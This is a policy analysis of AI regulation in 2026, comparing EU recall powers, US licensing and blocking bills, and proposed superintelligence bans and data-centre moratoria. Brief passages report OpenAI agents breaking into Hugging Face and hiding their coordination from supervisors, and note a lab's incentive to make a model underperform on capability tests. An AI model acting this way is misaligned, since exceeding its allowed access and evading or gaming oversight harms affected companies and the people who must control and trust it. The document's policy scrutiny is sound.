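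Scannell's reading fits the text better, since a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission's reading is more practical, but it allows a response only after the model has escaped, when a withdrawal is least useful. The information requests suggest that officials are trying to intervene earlier. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials are asking whether models run in environments they cannot escape. A company with other models on the European market would find it awkward to refuse to answer, whatever it thought of the exemption.

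The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission describes informal talks about compliance as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve if they fail. This approach suits a small office dealing with a cooperative company, but it would work less well against a developer that was hiding a problem.

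### What national authorities can halt

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, including "high-risk" ones such as tools that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. If a hospital's triage software, built on a general-purpose model, began sending heart-attack patients home, a French authority could order the software's maker to fix, withdraw or recall it. But only the Commission could act against the model's provider over the model itself, so the French authority would have to ask it to do so.

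The national power is broader in that an authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies fully with the Act but still endangers people, while the Commission needs an apparent infringement to impose an interim measure. The national power is also subject to more checks by other governments. If another country or the Commission objects to a national measure, the Commission decides whether it was justified. Under Article 81, as reproduced by Springlex, every member state must then restrict the system if the Commission approves the measure, and the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it if the Commission does not.

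The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed this division of labor. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive authority over many AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. One office can therefore deal with both a company's chatbot and the model behind it. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control of several areas, including law enforcement, border management and AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

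The omnibus left the powers over general-purpose models largely unchanged, but it postponed the main duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. One of these duties, which Perez discusses, is to ensure that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. This duty will not apply to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, until December 2027.

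### How the recall power became law

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI by intended purpose, which made it hard to classify a model that could be used for almost anything. The Council added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left most of the details for later. Parliament added duties for the developers of "foundation models" to its version in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Neither version gave the Commission the power to restrict or recall a model that is now in Article 93.

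Negotiators from the three institutions worked out the final rules in private. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding obligations on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise, reached on December 8 after three days of talks, created the systemic-risk class and put the Commission in charge. Public debate was mainly about whether to regulate these models at all and how far police could use facial recognition. The power to recall a model seems to have attracted little attention, perhaps because withdrawal and recall are familiar remedies in European product law.

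A full draft leaked in January 2024. Parliament approved the Act about seven weeks later, on March 13, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The law had been before legislators for three years, but the public had seen the recall clause only since the leak. As with the American packages, the vote covered the entire law, which has 113 articles. The Council gave its final approval on May 21.

The interim power received even less democratic scrutiny. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission held a public consultation on the draft regulation. The Commission later lengthened the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21. A committee of national representatives endorsed the text, but Parliament did not vote on it.

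Article 93 has no expiry date. The Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, but the Office is one of the Commission's own departments. The omnibus gave Parliament an earlier chance to reconsider the recall power. On June 16, 2026, four days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, Parliament adopted a compromise that negotiators had already agreed with the Council. Two political groups had tabled fourteen other amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but Parliament adopted none.

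## Licensing and the power to block a release

The European Commission's powers over a model mostly begin once a developer puts it on the market. Under a licensing law, the developer would need the government's permission first, so the model would stay off the market if the agency did nothing. Under a power to block releases, the developer could go ahead unless the agency objected. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had published three bills that would let the government stop a dangerous release. Only one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models.

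### When a review runs late

Suppose a lab finishes a model on March 1 and submits it for a government review that should take 60 days. By April 30 the evaluators have tested its hacking abilities but have not started the biology tests. A licensing law would keep the model off the market until they finish, whereas a blocking power would let the lab release it on May 1.

If the evaluators discover on May 21 that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, then without licensing the public has already been exposed to that risk for three weeks. The agency might still be able to shut down the service, but it could do little if the lab had published the weights. If the evaluators find nothing wrong, then under licensing the lab has lost three weeks of sales and its customers have waited three weeks for a harmless model.

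The default also affects what a court can do. A lab waiting for a license could sue over the delay, but American courts usually tell a slow agency to decide and leave the decision itself to the agency. Under a blocking power, the agency has to issue an order and give its reasons, and the lab can challenge them.

Under American drug law, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can start testing the drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency orders a hold. The stricter rule applies when the most people are exposed. An AI law could similarly let a developer supply a model to a few vetted partners unless the regulator objected, but require approval before a general release or the publication of weights.

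### Licensing proposals before 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. Under it, an independent body would have licensed companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework did not specify what a company would have to prove to get a license or how long the body could take to decide.

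Interest in licensing then faded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government, worried about overregulation, came to oppose even state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The milder consensus that remained was that developers should write and publish their own safety frameworks.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and forbid developers to deploy a model unless they took part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Unlike a licensing requirement, the bill makes deployment conditional on taking part in the tests rather than passing them. A developer that had handed over everything the department asked for could apparently release its model while the tests were still running,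 or after poor results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The executive branch has built something close to a licensing system without a statute. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not have imposed it without existing statutory authority or a new law. In July, HSF Kramer noted in *License to model* (2026) that the government had published none of the procedures or definitions for its voluntary reviews. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress, whose *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that by October outsiders still did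 not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

A secret framework makes it hard to tell a licensing requirement from a request. A developer that fears another order like the one Anthropic received is much like a license applicant, but has no deadline it can cite. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that the choice in 2026 is partly between a licensing system with published rules and one without them.

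### Three bills in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act with two House bills: a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Each of the three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require that advanced models be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

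The MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug-approval model, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The government would not have to find a danger to trigger the restriction. If the review ran late, the lab would have to wait.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any substantial modification, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The earlier example, a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations, would fall below this threshold. If the developer later trained the model with another 5 × 10^25 operations, and this counted as a substantial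 modification, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A company would become a frontier developer when it started training such a model, well before it had anything to release.

The July bill placed heavier duties on "large" and "very large" developers, defined by how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months. Unlike the revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act, this spending test can cover a start-up's first model.

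The July bill's duties rose with the size of the developer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, all frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer would also need a third party to certify that it was following the safety framework it had chosen. Only a very large developer would have to prove that its safety practices were good enough, and it would do so to a private evaluator called an "independent verification organization". The bill required these evaluators, rather than the developers, to hold a government license.

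It also gave the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. This power is broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act because the Secretary would not have to wait for an incident and could stop a training run. If a catastrophe was likely but months away, the word "imminent" might still make the power hard to use, as it would have in Canada.

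*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors. The revision also made the bill's federal rules a floor that states could exceed, whereas the July version would have blocked new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Letting states go further matters for emergency powers because California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs the same week.

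The revised FRONTIER Act is still the least prescriptive of the three bills and has no binding federal safety standards, which makes a blocking order harder to defend. If the law set a standard, such as a maximum success rate on a test of hacking ability, the regulator could compare the model with it. Without one, officials would have to persuade a judge that their assessment of the danger was better than the developer's, which the developer's own evaluator might support.

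### Evaluators inside the labs

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, which rely on private evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

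It is hard to tell whether the bill allows or forbids release by default. The Secretary has the power to block a release, but the duty to be tested first works like a license if the developer cannot deploy until the evaluators have finished. In the example of the late review, the outcome would depend on whether the developer had met its duty by submitting the model on March 1 or would meet it only when the biology tests were complete. Legislators could settle this in one sentence by giving the evaluators a deadline and stating what happens if they miss it.

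Testing before internal deployment fills a gap in rules that apply only to releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to it. Even the SAFE AI Act might not have covered the breach, because OpenAI could have said it was still testing the model and had not deployed it. But government evaluators working in the company could have asked whether the agents were properly isolated.

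The draft is also the first to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how fast they increase the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

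Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting them would achieve less than it seems. Suppose CAISI allowed a lab to double its training compute each year. With methods improving by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, as in Barnett's estimates, the lab's effective growth would be:

2 × 3 = 6 times a year at the low end

2 × 60 = 120 times a year at the high end

A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but CAISI would need a measure that developers could not easily manipulate. A lab whose model was close to the limit would have an incentive to make it perform badly on the test.

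The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, most of them would start in September 2028. By then, at the low end of Barnett's range, matching a model from the day of signing would take about a fifth of the original compute. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, but in the meantime the Secretary could halt a model without having inspectors in the labs who could tell when a halt was needed, and would depend on companies, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for warnings. Congress could reduce this problem by starting incident reporting and evaluator access at the same time as the halting power, and leaving the standards for later.

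Jacobs described the halting power as a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to seek compensation from OpenAI for its losses without waiting for an official to act.

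### What the companies propose

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill combines a threshold of 10^25 operations with a revenue test of $500 million and would let a court halt a model for 45 days. The bill's threshold for harm is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with ten deaths or $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act. An AI-caused blackout that killed 30 people and did $600 million in damage would meet the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold but not the draft bill's.

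This design requires the government to act and to convince a judge before the model is stopped. A 45-day halt would have been long enough for Anthropic to repair Fable 5, which took 18 days, but regulators took 20 months to clear the 737 MAX. Unless the court could extend its order, a developer with a problem that was hard to fix could wait until the halt expired.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The Commerce Department had already stopped two of Anthropic's models in June by letter, without going to a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat, but its argument that a judge should see the evidence is fair, and a court that could hear an urgent application the same day would delay the government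 only slightly.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed stronger measures than those in the draft. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for the government to have the power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would restrict use inside the lab, which a rule about releases does not cover.

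OpenAI's position has changed considerably since Altman's 2023 testimony. Its framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes, would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a release. If the review ran late, the developer could release the model anyway. The lab in the example could therefore release its model on May 1, even if the evaluators had finished on time and found the danger.

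An unfavorable evaluation would still have some effect, because anyone who later sued a developer that ignored it could use it as evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore treats liability for severe harm as what gives the other duties consequences. But OpenAI's framework states liability only as a general principle. Damages also come after the harm, and a lawsuit over a pandemic could easily bankrupt the developer without compensating most of the victims.

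### Capture, delay and competence

Critics of licensing often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Established companies can afford lawyers and months of testing that a new competitor may not be able to pay for. Suspicion is natural when the largest developers ask for regulation, though Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed their requests.

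High thresholds answer part of this objection because they exempt nearly every start-up, but large companies can still shape the rules that apply to them. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked senators to ensure that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (ARI (2026)). By that measure, the clause in the July FRONTIER Act that let large developers choose their own framework is a bigger capture risk than a license. Private evaluators carry a similar risk if the developers they judge can choose and pay them. Government evaluators avoid that risk but may hope for a job at the lab they evaluate, so a law should restrict moves from one to the other.

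The objection about innovation is stronger when a competitor can ignore the rule. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's June restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. If a Chinese lab published comparable weights while an American model waited for approval, customers could download the Chinese model, and the delay would protect nobody. In June, OpenAI accepted government control over who could use GPT-5.6 but said such control should not become the long-term default.

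A delay does more harm to developers when it is long or they can't plan for it. A 30-day review that runs alongside a developer's own safety tests might do almost no harm, while an open-ended review could last for the whole period in which the model would have led the market. A licensing law could limit the harm by letting the agency start its review before training ends and by requiring it to quickly approve any model no more dangerous than those already available. The second rule would have helped Anthropic, whose tests found that older models could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. But applying that rule mechanically would be risky, because a dangerous model approved by mistake would become grounds for approving others that are just as dangerous.

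Developers also worry about what they would have to hand over. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the audits and data-sharing in the draft behind the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk. The stronger argument is about security, because an agency holding the test results, and perhaps the weights, of every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies. Evaluators who work on the developer's own machines, as in the SAFE AI Act, need not take a copy away.

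An agency would also need enough staff to do the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. If each released four models a year and a team needed 30 days to evaluate one, a single team could handle 12 of the 20 models, leaving eight waiting at the end of the first year. Two teams could evaluate all 20 with a little time to spare. That is a manageable number of people, although their salaries would have to compete with those at the labs.

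The effect of understaffing depends on whether a model can be released before its review is finished. The institute observes that the requirement in OpenAI's framework binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, because a model can be released if CAISI misses its deadline. Under licensing, the same shortage would delay safe and dangerous models alike. Developers and their customers would complain to Congress, and officials would be tempted to approve models they had barely examined. A rushed license might be worse than none, because the developer could cite it later as proof that it had been careful.

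### Free speech and software licenses

American courts distrust laws that make people ask permission to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state film licensing system because it required exhibitors whose films were rejected to go to court and prove the censors wrong. The Court held that a censor must either grant the license or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must bear the burden of proof there. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, a law that treated the government's silence as a refusal would probably be unconstitutional. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to go to a judge and limits how long a halt can last, comes much closer to meeting the Court's conditions.

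Courts have not settled whether *Freedman* applies. In the nearest case, from the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read, and left open the status of code that only a machine can use.

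Model weights resemble the second kind. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government could use the same argument to defend refusing a license for an AI model because it could break into power grids, but its case would be much weaker if officials refused the license because they disliked the model's answers about elections.

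A developer can also argue that the model's replies are speech even if its weights are not. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other courts may disagree, especially if the speech rights at issue are those of users who want to read the replies, as they were in the TikTok cases.

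The James Madison Institute makes the political version of the objection. If a lab needs White House approval to earn revenue, officials can demand concessions, and the demands can move from safety to content. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. A law could lower the risk by listing the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, forbidding officials to consider the opinions a model expresses, and requiring written reasons and a quick hearing. Giving the decision to an agency whose head the president could not dismiss at will would also help, though the Supreme Court has become less willing to allow that arrangement.

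The government's legal position is probably weakest where licensing would be most useful. A developer that publishes its weights is doing something quite like what Bernstein wanted to do, and the release is irreversible. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers looks more like an ordinary business, and the government could shut that service down later.

### The debate record

The FRONTIER Act has been public the longest. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which appeared on June 4, 2026, and proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the shorter bill seven weeks later, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and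 the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The Hugging Face breach became public the same week, and one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the bill to respond to it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that he was pressing for new language on containing models and for a September markup, the session at which a committee debates and amends a bill. Trahan instead released a stronger version of the bill in November without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, though she said they were still talking.

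The other two texts are days old. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and asked for comments, then released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The outline let the public discuss the emergency power before the sponsors settled its wording, and Jacobs mentioned that power in her announcement. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Neither chamber has voted on any of the three, and bills Congress has not passed by early January will lapse with the session.

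Senate leaders have been negotiating separately. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a legal duty on developers to take reasonable steps against harm (a duty of care), and override state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush a bill through after the November elections, though a bipartisan bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing seemed far from agreement. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

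The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models is already in use, although Congress has not voted on it and the public has not seen its text. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

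## Moratoria and bans on superintelligence

A moratorium prohibits an activity until a date or condition fixed in the law, and a permanent ban prohibits it indefinitely, whereas a licensing law lets developers apply for permission. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, sponsored both a moratorium and a ban. The moratorium bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, would stop the construction of AI data centers. The ban, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would outlaw superintelligence, usually understood as AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. It would probably also outlaw many models that companies already sell.

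Such laws come in four designs, which leave different amounts of discretion to the executive:

- A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. Officials cannot grant exceptions, although prosecutors still choose whom to charge.
- A pause until a regulator is ready lets the executive influence how long it lasts, because the executive hires the staff and writes the rules.
- A pause until the legislature passes another law leaves the president only a signature or a veto.
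- A pause that begins at a trigger leaves officials little choice if the trigger is a measured quantity, such as training compute. It leaves them a lot if someone has to judge that AI has become too dangerous.

The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a pause until a regulator is ready. The data center bill relies on a later law. None of the leading AI bills in Congress would impose a general pause when a trigger is met.

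### Two definitions of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had two definitions. The first covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

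The September 23 text raised the threshold in the first definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The change affects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning without surpassing it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). If Brockman was right, the earlier wording, "match or exceed", would have made Astra illegal, whereas the later wording does not cover a model that only equals people.

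It is still unclear which people a model has to outperform to count as superintelligent. Suppose a court tested a model on 100 mental tasks, and the model did better than the average adult on 70 but better than the best specialist on only 20. It would be superintelligent if the standard were the average adult, but not if it were the best specialist. The choice of tasks could also change the result, since a list full of coding and translation would favor the model and a list full of visual puzzles might not.

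The second definition is harder to apply before a disaster. Nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, so a prosecutor would have to infer that ability from lesser ones and persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Most cases would probably depend on another part of the bill, which bans those lesser abilities.

### The precursor traits and models already on sale

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and the ban on deployment covers use inside the company. Bills that apply only when a developer offers a model to outsiders do not cover such internal use.

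The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Leading models of late 2026 already seem to have several of these traits. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 as exceptionally good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents hid their coordination from the people supervising them. Deception may be the broadest trait, because almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game or write a convincing lie on request. A literal reading could therefore cover models far below the frontier.

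Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would therefore outlaw the AI that frontier labs are developing now. The best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two abilities on the bill's list.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. This does not answer the charge that the bill would ban today's best models. The sponsors could reply that they intend to ban them, since they cited those models' abilities as a reason to act. They could also point out that the new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might repair a model instead of destroying it. However, developers do not yet know how to remove a model's ability to deceive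 without also removing its ability to write fiction.

The bill's licensing provisions and precursor clause also fit together poorly. The regulator would license advanced AI once the pause ended, so the drafters evidently expected some advanced models to be legal. But if the precursor clause means what it seems to, the regulator would have few models left to license.

If almost every leading lab had violated the ban, the executive would also have more discretion than the ban appears to give it. The Justice Department could not prosecute every company at once, and it might start with the one the president liked least. Many observers already suspected that motive when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June. The sponsors could reduce this risk by replacing "could lead to" with measurable standards, such as success at a particular kind of attack without human help.

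### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A board of experts would advise the department. After the pause, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public release. These rules would be stricter than those in Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which the main decision comes when a model is ready for release.

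How long the pause lasted would depend largely on the president. A president who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and issue brief rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave some posts empty. Congress could also affect the timing by delaying confirmations or refusing money for salaries. The Atomic Energy Commission took five months to open after Truman signed the law creating it in 1946, even though it inherited a working organization from the Army. A department starting with no staff would take longer, and writing the rules would add more time.

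Suppose the pause lasted two years. Developers could still train models just below 10^25 operations. If better methods kept reducing the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year, the low end of Barnett's range, the largest legal run at the end of the pause would match a run today of:

3 × 3 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is 1.5 times the 6 × 10^25 run in the earlier examples. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer large runs to test their ideas on. But a fixed compute threshold would only slow progress, and the precursor ban would have to cover whatever developers achieved below the threshold.

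The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning dissolution. Dissolution would be a far stronger deterrent than the fines in other AI bills, which a large company might choose to pay.

The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Developers often cannot tell before training which abilities a model will acquire, so a chief executive who approved a large run could be risking prison if they knew the model might be better at hacking than the previous one, even if they hoped it would not be. Supporters of the bill would regard that as a reason not to start the run. The ban also covers possession, which would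 put a researcher who downloaded a published model to study its weaknesses in a more difficult position.

### Casar's narrower ban

According to Reason, METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

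Casar has not published the text of his ban. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders, but as Reason notes, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A definition would be hard to write. The danger that worries Casar is greatest when no person chooses the experiments, but programmers have used software to build better software for decades, and an AI company today might have a model write most of its code while people still choose the experiments.

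A law could require a person to approve every change an AI system makes to its successor. If the system proposed 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, the person would have about 29 seconds for each, and the approval would mean little. Congress could instead limit the share of research that AI carries out, but it would need a way to measure research. The draft SAFE AI Act would let a regulator limit capability growth and require human oversight, instead of setting a fixed limit in statute. This is more adaptable than a ban, but it depends on the regulator's willingness to use these powers.

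### The data center moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first bill of its kind. The bill would immediately stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

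*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders's Senate office, 2026) states that the later safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in its economic gains, and that it does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. A law that dealt only with dangerous models, however well, would therefore leave the moratorium in place.

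No official could waive the moratorium, and it would continue until Congress acted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 likewise barred sharing industrial information with other countries until Congress acted. A president who favored the moratorium could veto a law lifting it and, as with a declared emergency, would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto. If Congress passed an AI law, companies and opponents of data centers might disagree about whether it was strong enough to meet the moratorium's conditions. Congress could prevent a lawsuit by stating in that law that the moratorium was over.

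The bill would be weak as an emergency measure. A ban on new buildings would not stop a model in an existing data center from copying itself onto other machines, and developers could keep training on the chips they had. But the moratorium would be easy to enforce, because a large building site is hard to hide, and it would limit how much computing power developers could add in later years.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. Few countries would meet this standard, and the United States itself would not meet it until it passed the law ending the moratorium.

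### Pauses that wait for a trigger

A true pause trigger would let development continue until a measurement showed that it had become too dangerous. The law would have to specify what to measure, who measures it, which projects must then stop and how they can restart.

Training compute is the simplest measure. A trigger of 10^25 operations would amount to an immediate pause, since developers passed that level long ago. If Congress chose 10^27 instead, 20,000 chips running at the speed used in the earlier examples would need almost four years to reach it, while 200,000 chips would need about 145 days. The trigger would thus affect only the largest installations at first, though better methods would over time let smaller runs produce equally dangerous models.

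Developers could also try to divide the work. One might train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, have it write training data, and use the data to train a second model with another 9 × 10^24. Neither run reaches 10^25 by itself. Keep the Future Human, an essay on controlling advanced AI, proposes counting every computation that could have changed a model's output. The first model's training could have changed the second model's answers, so the second model's total would be at least 1.8 × 10^25.

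A trigger based on capability would be closer to the danger. A law might stop all larger training runs once any model could, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. But the tests would have to detect the ability before criminals found it, and a company might have reasons both for and against reporting its own result, because its rivals would have to stop along with it.

AI companies have already made similar promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and cites later promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development in similar circumstances. It claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. This claim is a little harsh on OpenAI,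 which in August paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and what would be enough to resume, and it released Astra within weeks.

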